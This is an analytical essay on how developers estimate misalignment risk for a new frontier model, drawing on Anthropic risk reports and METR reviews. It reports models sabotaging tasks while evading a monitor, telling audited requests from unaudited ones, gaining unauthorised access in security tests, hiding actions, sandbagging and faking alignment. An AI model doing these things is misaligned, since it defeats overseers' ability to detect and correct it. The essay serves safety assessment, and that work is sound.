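As a remedy, the author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether each should raise or lower the estimated risk. One suggested warning sign is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help.

Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree, before testing Model N, to watch for attempts to switch off its monitoring. Both think a dangerous model would have a 60% chance of making such an attempt in testing, and a harmless one a 2% chance. An attempt has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it would raise the optimist's credence that Model N is dangerous from 1% to 23% and the pessimist's from 30% to 93%. If the model makes no attempt, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.98, or about 0.41, and their credences fall to 0.4% and 15%.

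Both should then oppose the release if they see an attempt. If they see no attempt, they still disagree, and neither's credence is close to 1 in 10,000. The remedy justifies alarm much better than it justifies a rating of "very low".

It also requires more agreement than the author asks for. If the two sides agree only that an attempt would be bad news, they know which way to move their credences but not how far, so they also need to agree on numbers like the 60% and the 2%. They have never seen a dangerous model at this level, so the 60% is another credence that isn't based on an observed frequency. A pessimist who thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well might lower the 60% to 2%, and a clean result would then be no evidence of safety.

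An AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources may already be out of control, and this would probably happen after the release decision. Even so, agreeing in advance on how to interpret results prevents either side from claiming afterwards that its framework predicted whatever happened.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A developer could also admit that its evidence doesn't support a single number. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. For Model N, the members' probabilities of the harm event might range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

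An imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities, preserves information that a single number loses. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 50%. Imprecise credences can show that the first person has much more evidence, with exactly 50% for the first and anything from 0 to 100% for the second. Similarly, "1 in 10,000" could be based on a long record or on none. A range would usually show the difference, although a wide range can also result from plentiful evidence that conflicts.

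A range can also represent disagreement inside a company better than an average can. Suppose two engineers agree that Model N's filters and monitoring fail independently of each other, but one thinks each fails 1 time in 10 and the other thinks each fails 1 time in 1,000. Averaging their opinions gives a failure rate of about 5% for each safeguard and a 0.5% chance that both fail. If the safeguards were independent, the averaged failure rates would give only about a 0.26% chance that both fail. The averages therefore imply that the failures are linked, which neither engineer believes.

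Imprecise credences can keep people from learning from evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. If the range for "Model N is dangerous" runs from 1% to 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.001 narrows it to between 0.001% and 0.04%. But if the range runs from 0 to 100%, the same evidence leaves it unchanged. Committee members who are certain can't change their minds, and the others still fill the range between them.

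Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Excluding the most extreme opinions does allow learning, but it can be slow. If the range starts at 0.01% to 99.99%, the same strong evidence still leaves the upper end at 91%. The developer then has to justify excluding more of the pessimistic opinions, which again raises the question of which starting opinions are reasonable.

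Evidence can widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose the developer thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that an ambiguous test run was harmful. It uses an automated grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless runs, but that accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the grader's verdict is "harmful", the probability that the run was harmful equals the grader's accuracy, so the developer's credence widens from 50% to everything between 0 and 100%. The verdict "harmless" has the same effect. It seems strange that either verdict should make the developer less certain, but defenders reply that each committee member has responded sensibly to the verdict.

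Imprecise credences can also make decisions difficult. The philosopher Adam Elga described someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet, considered alone, has some committee members against it, so the person might refuse both. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. He later accepted critics' point that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets, but those rules give odd results in other cases.

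Committee members who put the risk from Model N near one in a million would release it, and those who put it near 1 in 100 would not. One cautious rule is to release the model only if every member accepts the risk. The decision then depends entirely on the highest probability in the range, so critics and developers would argue about the 1 in 100 just as they would have argued about a single number.

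## Extrapolating from less capable models

A developer that has to choose a starting credence about Model N will naturally look at the 12 models it already knows. Anthropic does this openly. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed experience with earlier models as part of the basis for its "prior estimates" of misalignment risk. It calls this reasoning a continuity argument, and the premises are roughly these:

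> Earlier models were too poor at hiding things to have pursued dangerous goals unnoticed through extensive use, and nobody noticed any of them doing so. The developer made the new model in a similar way, and it resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter. So the new model probably has no dangerous goals either.

A dangerous goal here is one that the model pursues consistently, that its developer didn't intend, and that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic inferred from the clean record that its development process "tends to produce" models without such goals. This is a claim about a propensity in the philosophers' sense, and Anthropic extends it to the new model because that model is similar to the earlier ones.

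The argument is better than counting catastrophes, because Model N's predecessors lacked the ability to cause one. A model can have a bad goal that it can't achieve, and people are more likely to discover the goal if the model is also bad at hiding it. The weakness of the earlier models therefore makes their record more informative about their goals.

The argument covers only harm that comes from a model's own goals. If Model N's new ability is to replace scarce weapons experts, the main danger is a person who asks it for help, and a model with no bad goals might still give that help.

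### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5

The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic's (2025) trial assessment of Claude Opus 4, contains an early version of the argument. An appendix compares Opus 4 with its immediate predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers and staff had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in it. They had found no viable attempt at sabotage. Because the two models differed only to "a moderate degree", Anthropic took this record as partial reassurance about Opus 4.

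Anthropic also listed conditions under which its conclusions would carry over to later models. One is that progress stays gradual. This condition fails if a new model goes through at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous covered model, or if its pre-training brings gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. Other conditions concern the model's ability to deceive, the monitoring of its behaviour and the company's security.

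Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, because both had become more aware of being tested and Sonnet also had additional capabilities. Anthropic had released both models before it finished the report, so the report's conclusions didn't cover the company's newest models even when it was published. Anthropic still deserves credit for writing down what would make it stop trusting the extrapolation and for acting on it.

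Anthropic measured the fivefold limit from the previous covered model instead of from Opus 4, the model it had studied closely. Three successive models could each be a fourfold step beyond the last, within the limit, and the third would be 64 times beyond Opus 4. One of the other conditions might catch this.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an appendix on the model's continuity with past models. Its general risk report that month also had a section on experience with prior models. In April, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the capability gap between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. Anthropic still had a "moderately strong" prior belief that training hadn't produced a model with coherent misaligned goals, but it was less confident of this than it had been for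 earlier models.

Anthropic repeated the argument in August as Claim 3.1 of its next risk report. Based on experience with its earlier models, it considered "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" unlikely in the models it was assessing, mainly Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. (Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, unlike context-dependent misalignment, which needs particular circumstances.) The limitations listed in Section 2.16.2 of the same report include the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If that happened between one model and the next, experience with the first would be a poor guide to the second.

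| Report | Main models | Rating of the risk from misaligned actions | Continuity argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Partial reassurance, with conditions for later models |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Appendix on past models |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Less weight than before |
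| August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 | "Low" | Claim 3.1, with a warning about sudden change |

### Whether earlier models could have hidden a goal

The evidence that earlier models were bad at hiding things comes partly from tests in which researchers ask a model to be sneaky. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a second AI model that monitors it suspicious. Anthropic found that when the monitor could read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in none. Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning, despite clear instructions not to. When the models had a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 16% of attempts and Opus 4 in 26%.

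Opus 4 was better at sabotage than its predecessor but worse at concealing it. That is reassuring as long as a model has to think in writing before it does anything harmful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questions that condition. METR "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss.

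METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and partly because of experience with previous models. The second reason is a little circular, since if the tests can miss instinctual reasoning, they could have missed it in the previous models too.

The value of a clean record depends heavily on how well a model could have hidden a dangerous goal. Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that an earlier model had such a goal, and that people would have noticed the goal unless the model hid it. If a model with such a goal had a 5% chance of hiding it throughout its use, a clean record lowers the credence to about 0.6%. If the chance was 50%, the credence falls only to 5.3%. If the chance was 100%, the credence stays at 10%, however long the model behaved well.

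Models are moving in the wrong direction on this scale. Anthropic found Mythos Preview better than earlier models at keeping its written reasoning covert, and thought it struggled less with subtlety. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged in August that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

The evidence from Model N's predecessors depends on what those models could hide, so Model N's own skill at hiding things doesn't weaken it. That skill becomes a problem when the developer assesses the next model and wants to count Model N's clean record as evidence, but can't be sure that the record means anything.

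The premises also conflict, because the predecessors most like Model N are the latest ones, which were also the best at hiding things. The most trustworthy clean records come from the oldest and weakest models, which resemble Model N least. If the last four of the 12 models could have hidden a dangerous goal, only eight informative records remain. Laplace's rule then gives the next model a 1 in 10 chance of having such a goal, instead of 1 in 14. This small increase understates the loss, because the four excluded records come from the models most like Model N.

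### Whether anyone would have noticed

Even when a model is bad at hiding misbehaviour, the misbehaviour can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The descriptions Anthropic gave in February and April of its experience with earlier models therefore missed at least one incident that had already happened.

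Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These incidents don't show that any model had a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security, together with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, the models were trying too hard to do their assigned work, which is consistent with the premise that none of them showed a dangerous goal of its own.

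The incidents cast more doubt on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed such a goal. thezvi points out that the company didn't notice its models' unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a large review, and asks whether Anthropic can be so sure it would notice models going wrong.

The earlier calculation can include this doubt. Suppose again that a model with a dangerous goal has a 5% chance of hiding it, but that people overlook the signs 40% of the time when it fails. Such a model then has a 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%, chance of a clean record. That record lowers a 10% credence that the model has a dangerous goal only to 4.6%, instead of 0.6%.

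A 40% rate of overlooking misalignment is probably too pessimistic for a pervasive goal. A model that pursued the same aim across millions of conversations would give people many chances to catch it, and even thezvi, who is sceptical of much of the report, thinks Anthropic would probably know about it. A goal that appears only in rare circumstances is much easier to miss. thezvi objects that the rare circumstance could be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested, in which case the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is not very reassuring.

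Anthropic has a partial answer to this. If its training methods tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, the models' behaviour should have changed after release, at least in settings they confidently classified as real use. Anthropic saw no major change of this kind in Sonnet 3.7. The problems users ran into, such as code written to pass one particular test, had generally shown up before release. This comparison between testing and real use is useful evidence, but the developer can't have it for Model N until after the release decision.

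### Whether the new model is similar enough

Outsiders have trouble checking how similar two models are, because the details are commercially sensitive. In the public version of the pilot report, Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much more computing power it had effectively used for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 3.7, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR saw the full version and agreed that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. It thought these redactions were appropriate, but said they were the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

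Developers also keep changing how they train models, often for good reasons. Some of the training of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on what those models wrote. This is an improvement, but it means the older models' record is evidence about a training process that Anthropic has since changed.

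Similar capability isn't enough either, because a model can stop resembling its predecessors in a way that matters without a large jump in general ability. For example, the only reason Anthropic gave for excluding Haiku 4.5 from the pilot report was its greater awareness of tests.

By April 2026 the resemblance in capability had weakened, and Anthropic based its argument on "the aspects of model development most relevant for alignment". This makes sense if a model's goals depend on its training rather than its capability. But the same training might teach different things to models of different capability. For example, a reward for passing a software test might teach a weak model to write better code and a strong one to tamper with the test. Since the training method would be the same, the weak model's good behaviour would be due to its weakness.

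### The change from "very low" to "low"

According to thezvi, Anthropic thought in August that its individual claims added up to a "very low" risk, but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The company had become less sure of its whole case, though it hadn't given up any premise of the continuity argument. That loss of confidence is reasonable after a year in which it found several things it had overlooked.

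METR has reviewed most of these reports, and it has tended to accept the level of risk while disputing how Anthropic arrived at it. It agreed with the pilot report that the risk was "very low", but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how much the case for Opus 4's unreliability relied on test results, on informal impressions and on continuity with earlier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, calls the evidence generally clear but asks for more analysis in places. The main exception is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, which found the conclusion itself inadequately supported.

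METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in a heading that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

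METR's agreement is some evidence, because METR has seen material that the public hasn't, but it isn't fully independent confirmation. METR relied on experience with previous models when it reviewed Opus 4, and on several uneventful weeks of public use when it reviewed Opus 4.6. If the record of past models is misleading, Anthropic and METR could make the same mistake.

The second August review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), raises a different problem. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research. A developer that extrapolates from lower capability levels needs to know when its models have moved past them, and here two well-informed organisations disagreed about whether they had.

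### Predicting ability and predicting conduct

If ability rises smoothly, a developer can at least foresee when a model will reach a new level. However, different measures of the trend can give different results. thezvi reports that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on one general index of capability, which is about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 is therefore a small step on the index but a large one on the substitution test, where Mythos 5 was a step backwards.

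Progress can also speed up. According to a 2026 post on LessWrong, Anthropic's August report shows that the capabilities of its models have grown faster than linearly, but not fast enough to meet the company's own definition of a doubled rate of progress. If a company keeps to its usual release schedule while progress speeds up, the gap in capability between successive models grows, and the continuity argument gets weaker with each release.

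Steady overall progress can also hide a jump in one ability. In another of the pilot report's tests, a model answered a long series of requests and tried to give at least one harmful answer, but none on the requests that auditors would check. When the audited requests looked different from the rest, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 6.3% of the time over 5,000 requests, and Opus 4 75.3%. Anthropic called this concerning, although it noted that the two kinds of request were easy to tell apart. When nothing distinguished them, Opus 4 did worse than Sonnet 3.7.

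Anthropic had called the differences between these same two models moderate. The ability to tell when auditors are watching is also among the worst abilities to increase suddenly, because it directly affects whether a clean record is evidence of safety.

Predicting how a model will behave is a separate problem from predicting what it will be able to do. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated its risk higher than that of earlier models because it was more capable and people used it with less supervision, so its remaining faults could do more harm. It sometimes ignored instructions to get around technical obstacles. Monitoring found it being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million responses.

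Anthropic's alignment results might well show steady improvement, but this trend in behavior is trustworthy only if the models couldn't have faked it. A model with a hidden goal would have good reason to produce the same results.

METR suggested that a misaligned model could also fake the trend in ability by deliberately doing badly on tests while it waited for more capable successors. Anthropic had argued that this was very unlikely for Opus 4, whose reliability fitted a pattern of gradual improvement. For the pattern to be false, models would have had to go quickly from being genuinely unreliable to being reliable and good at pretending otherwise. This argument is good when models improve slowly, but it is less convincing after a jump like the one to Mythos Preview, because people have then observed a quick change.

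### How much weight the lineage deserves

Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight in April 2026, but it didn't put a number on the weight. A made-up example shows how much depends on that number. Suppose that Model N's lineage suggests a 1% probability that it has a dangerous goal, while a broader class, such as the first versions of complicated new machines, suggests a 20% probability of a comparably serious hidden fault. If the developer gives the lineage a weight of *w* and the broader class the rest, its credence should be

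*w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 20%.

With a weight of 0.9 on the lineage, this is 0.9% + 2%, or 2.9%. With a weight of 0.5, it is 0.5% + 10%, or 10.5%. Two people can therefore accept the same record and the same two figures and still differ by a factor of more than three. Even at 0.9, over two-thirds of the total comes from the broader class, which has only a tenth of the weight. Polishing the 1% by studying the old models more closely would barely change the result. (These are probabilities of a dangerous goal. The probability of the harm event is a different matter, since a model with a dangerous goal might fail to achieve it.)

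thezvi's main objection to Claim 3.1 seems to be of this kind. thezvi accepted the first two parts of the claim but feared that Anthropic was "over-indexing" in the third, which is to say that it gave something too much weight.

The weight is in effect a credence that Model N is like its predecessors in this respect. The developer can't determine it from the predecessors alone. Suppose one theory is that the developer's training produces safe goals at every level of capability, and another is that it does so only up to the level below Model N's. Both theories predict 12 models without dangerous goals, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and anyone who began with a weight of 0.5 should still have a weight of 0.5 after the twelfth model, or after a hundred more at the lower levels.

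An optimist might reply that we can also count the steps from one model to the next. There were 11, and none of them introduced a dangerous goal. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 13 chance that the next step will break the pattern, so the lineage should get a weight of 12/13, and the credence comes to about 2.5%. This is a fair use of the data, and roughly what people mean when they say that each new model has turned out fine so far.

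But the step to Model N crosses into a new capability level, and perhaps only one of the 11 earlier steps was comparably large. If only that one counts, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a break, the weight falls to two-thirds, and the credence rises to 7.3%. If a step to a new level is unlike any of the earlier ones, there are no steps to count. The estimate therefore still depends on the choice of reference class, which is now a class of steps between models instead of a class of models.

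The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may eventually provide useful evidence, since it was unusually large and people can watch how it turns out. But Mythos Preview is also better at hiding things than earlier models, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than theirs was. To justify a weight close to 1, a developer would need a reason to believe that its training shapes a model's goals the same way at the new level as at the old ones, and more examples of well-behaved weaker models can't provide one.

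## Mechanistic evidence as a substitute for frequencies

Understanding how training works might give the developer a reason to expect training to have the same results at Model N's level. Mechanistic evidence is evidence about how a system came about and how it works inside, rather than counts of what it did. People use it to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, such as a particular asteroid hitting Earth or a new type of reactor melting down.

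### Asteroids and reactors

When astronomers discover an asteroid that might hit Earth, they measure its position on several nights and calculate which orbits fit the measurements. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. The astronomers use the law of gravity to project a large sample of these orbits forward, and the share that hits Earth is the probability of an impact.

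In a simplified version, the asteroid's possible positions on the critical day form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely, with Earth in the middle. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the probability of an impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 200,000 km, the probability rises to 6.4% if Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it isn't. Something like this happened with asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA's probability that it would hit Earth in 2032 reached about 3% in February 2025, then fell below 0.01% within a week as astronomers made more observations.

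Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact without counting earlier impacts, but the calculation still uses frequencies. They know how large telescope errors tend to be because they have made a huge number of measurements. The law of gravity lets them convert the frequencies of those errors into a probability of impact.

Engineers can do the same for a new reactor with familiar parts. One of their tools is the fault tree, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to every combination of causes that could produce it (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). An event tree works forwards from one initial event to its possible consequences.

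Suppose the reactor melts down if it loses outside power, both backup generators fail to start, and the operators can't restore power in time. Records from other plants show that outside power fails once in ten years, that each generator fails once in 100 starts, and that operators fail to restore power one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly probability of a meltdown is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

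But if 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both generators, such as bad fuel, the total rises to about six in a million. The tree also includes only the causes the engineers thought of. If a flood that disables everything happens once in 10,000 years, it is about 17 times as likely as all the other causes combined. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators.

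Both methods need a true model of the process, measured inputs and a nearly complete list of the ways the event could happen. The asteroid calculation meets these conditions unusually well, because physicists understand gravity, telescopes supply the inputs, and an asteroid can only hit Earth by crossing its path. The reactor calculation is weakest on the third condition, because its list may be incomplete.

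### A tree for Model N

AI developers already break down risk in a similar way. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. It assessed these two steps separately for six pathways to harm, including planting flaws in code to help a later misaligned model and copying the model's own weights to outside computers.

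The table gives a similar breakdown for Model N, covering only harm from the model's own goals. The probabilities are made up, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | What the developer could base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives Model N a dangerous goal | 1% | Knowledge of how training works |
| Tests before release fail to reveal the goal | 20% | Tests on deliberately misaligned models |
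| The model tries to cause the harm event within a year | 50% | Guesses about the model's strategy |
| Filters and monitoring fail to stop it | 10% | Staged attacks on the safeguards |

The product is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. However, the 10% has to be the safeguards' failure rate for models that have already got past the tests. Suppose the developer estimated it for dangerous models in general. Suppose also that one dangerous model in ten is so good at hiding things that it gets past both the tests and the safeguards, while the safeguards stop all the others. The tests may still miss 20% of dangerous models and the safeguards 10%, but the chance that both fail is 10%, not 2%, because skill at hiding things defeats both, like bad fuel in the generators. The total is then 1 in 2,000.

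The inputs are also much worse than the reactor's. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI fill such gaps with expert judgement. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each tactic succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and a computer simulation combines them. This makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement and to notice mistakes. For example, if the method predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, people can look for the error.

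Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI. Breaking one credence into four can still improve the estimate, because someone who knows a lot about monitoring may know nothing about training, but it doesn't turn the credence into a measurement.

They also model only a representative selection of scenarios, because there are too many to cover. That is reasonable for comparing risks, but the total risk can be below 1 in 10,000 only if the omitted scenarios are very unlikely. Anthropic listed six pathways in April and eight in August, adding sabotage of other AI developers' research and of government decisions. In April, it had left out harm through outside use because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. The list therefore grew because the conditions of use changed, not because someone found a gap. Model N's new capability also changes what is possible,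 and the pathways it adds are harder to predict.

### Roulette wheels and random seeds

The 1% probability of a dangerous goal is the hardest number in the tree to justify, because it depends on details of training that nobody can measure. But a mechanism can sometimes determine a probability almost regardless of such details, as the mathematician Henri Poincaré showed with a roulette wheel.

Suppose the wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and the result depends only on how far it turns. The croupier's habits then hardly matter, for the same reason that it hardly matters who tosses a coin. If the spread of distances has a single peak of height *h* and each sector has width *ε*, then

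|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ *hε*.

If the distances are spread evenly over ten turns, *h* is 0.1 per turn and *ε* is 1/36 of a turn, so the probability of red is within 0.3 percentage points of one-half. If the croupier has a favourite distance and the peak is three times as high, the probability is still within about 0.8 points of one-half. This argument is called the method of arbitrary functions because the function describing the croupier's habits can be almost anything.

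The philosopher Michael Strevens built a general theory of probability on this idea. Its key condition, which he calls microconstancy, is that every small range of starting conditions produces the outcomes in nearly the same proportions.

Training also starts from random weights, set by the seed. If the starting weights that lead to dangerous models were scattered evenly among all the possible ones, almost any way of choosing the weights would give the same probability of a dangerous model. But the developer would still need to know what proportion lead to one. Nobody can see that it is one in ten thousand by looking at the training process, the way they can see that nearly half of a roulette wheel is red.

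Safe and dangerous outcomes may not be finely mixed across seeds, either. Perhaps nearly every seed would yield a dangerous model if the rewards were flawed and a safe one if they were sound. Similarly, if a roulette wheel had one red half and one black half and never made a full turn, the result would depend on how the croupier usually spun it. The developer's 1% would then be its credence that the rewards were flawed, and the randomness of training would not support that figure.

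### Mechanisms and differences

A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats often come before sudden death, so suppressing them seemed certain to save lives. A large trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, had frequencies but no mechanism that other doctors accepted. Deaths from childbed fever fell sharply after doctors started washing their hands in a chlorine solution, but many doctors rejected the finding.

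The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson concluded from cases like these that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence of both a mechanism and difference-making. The mechanism links the cause to the effect, and difference-making means that the effect becomes more or less common when the cause is present. Critics reply that a large, well-run trial can be enough without a known mechanism.

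The critics may be right about medicine, but Model N's developer can't run such a trial, because the trial would need many models at the new level. The developer claims that its training causes models to have safe goals. To meet Russo and Williamson's standard, it needs to know both how training shapes goals and what happens when the training is different. Even then, it would have established a cause but not a probability, just as doctors knew that smoking causes lung cancer before they could say how likely a particular smoker was to get it.

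### Audits of training incentives

One way to look for a mechanism is to check what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in many environments, each of which sets tasks and scores the model's attempts. If an environment gives a high score for cheating, the model may learn to cheat.

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training environments for ways to earn reward without doing the task, and for instructions that didn't match the rewards. It found and fixed numerous problems, but it hadn't measured how effective the check was. It also knew from the model's bad behavior in training that some faulty environments had slipped through.

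A separate audit looked for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. It rated environments on whether they rewarded goals that extend far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment received a high rating, and staff found nothing worrying when they reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand.

These audits can detect only some of the ways in which a model might go wrong. Anthropic listed five possible sources of misalignment:

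| Source | How it arises | Detectable in the later training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment | Training rewards a bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Training rewards one bad behaviour, and the model develops different, possibly worse ones | Yes |
| Pre-training misalignment | The model picks up a bad behaviour from its initial training text, and later training doesn't remove it | No |
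| Proxy misalignment | The examples look harmless one by one but together teach the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides misaligned reasoning and behaves well on purpose | No |

Anthropic believes pre-training misalignment is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models. Anthropic also suggested an example of proxy misalignment, in which rewarding long-term planning could in theory teach a model to seek power, even if every plan the model made in training was harmless.

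Anthropic expected these two sources to be less severe because it saw no reason for them to produce consistent, strategic or covert misalignment. It limited this judgement to "current capability levels". That may be fair for a model like Mythos Preview, but a developer can't simply carry the judgement over to Model N, the first model beyond those levels.

The developer could at least estimate how much an audit misses. Suppose two teams check the same environments separately. One finds 90 faulty environments, the other finds 60, and 54 are on both lists. The first team found 90% of the second team's faulty environments, so it probably found about 90% of all of them. That suggests a total of about 100. The teams together found 96, so they missed about four. The estimated total is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to spot, and it covers only the two sources that the training data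 can reveal.

### Deliberately misaligned models

Researchers can test what causes misalignment by deliberately changing a model's training. Anthropic set out to train misaligned models and produced some, but found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This suggests that the normal process isn't close to a dangerous one. If a slight change in the rewards were enough to produce a schemer, developers would be much more likely to produce one by accident.

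These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models. Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was much more capable, which "significantly limits our confidence" in applying the findings to it. A weak model may fail to develop a subtle strategy because it is incapable of one. The drug trial at least tested the same kind of patients that doctors had been treating.

Anthropic used similar evidence in Claim 3.2 of its August risk report. It argued that a model was unlikely to become pervasively misaligned unless someone trained it to, and that people would notice if one did so by accident, because the misaligned models Anthropic had created weren't subtle. But it had become less confident of this since an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in July. That seems right, since OpenAI presumably hadn't meant to train a model that would do this.

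The argument from subtlety has another weakness. If an experiment produced a model that was misaligned but very good at hiding it, the researchers might record the experiment as a failure to produce misalignment. Their collection of misaligned models would then contain only obvious ones, even if subtle ones were common.

The number of experiments matters too. If researchers try 30 small changes to the training and none produces a subtly misaligned model, the 95% upper bound on the share of such changes that would produce one is about 10%. This bound assumes the 30 changes are a random sample of the mistakes a developer might make, but in practice they are the mistakes the researchers thought of.

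In Claim 3.3, Anthropic argued that a model was highly unlikely to show severe, pervasive misalignment in deployment if nothing similar had appeared in training. This is plausible if the misalignment is a habit, since there is no reason a habit would appear only in deployment. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well in order to get a high score, because deployment may not provide the score that training always does.

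### Reasoning and internal activity

The most direct way to find out why a model behaves well would be to examine its reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not explain what it does, and it has become less informative as models get better at keeping information out of it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of this in two unfinished versions of OpenAI's model o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They looked for reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the models discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at getting a high score from it in 39–42%. So at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

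Interpretability research tries to make up for the lack of frequencies by studying a model's internal activity. In principle, it could distinguish a model that behaves well sincerely from one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, even if both give the same answers. Anthropic cited this kind of evidence for its recent models, but described the investigation as "limited".

Suppose the developer has a detector that reads Model N's internal activity. It flags 95% of deliberately misaligned models and 1% of normal ones. If it did not flag Model N, that would be excellent evidence, lowering a 1% credence that the model has a dangerous goal to about 0.05%.

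But the developer trained the detector on weaker models with artificial goals. It may not recognise a natural goal in a model like Model N, in which case it would raise an alarm no more often than it does for a normal model. If the chance of this is 50%, the absence of an alarm lowers the credence only to about 0.5%. Testing the detector on more of the old models would barely lower this figure, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether it works on the new one.

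### Changing what a model believes

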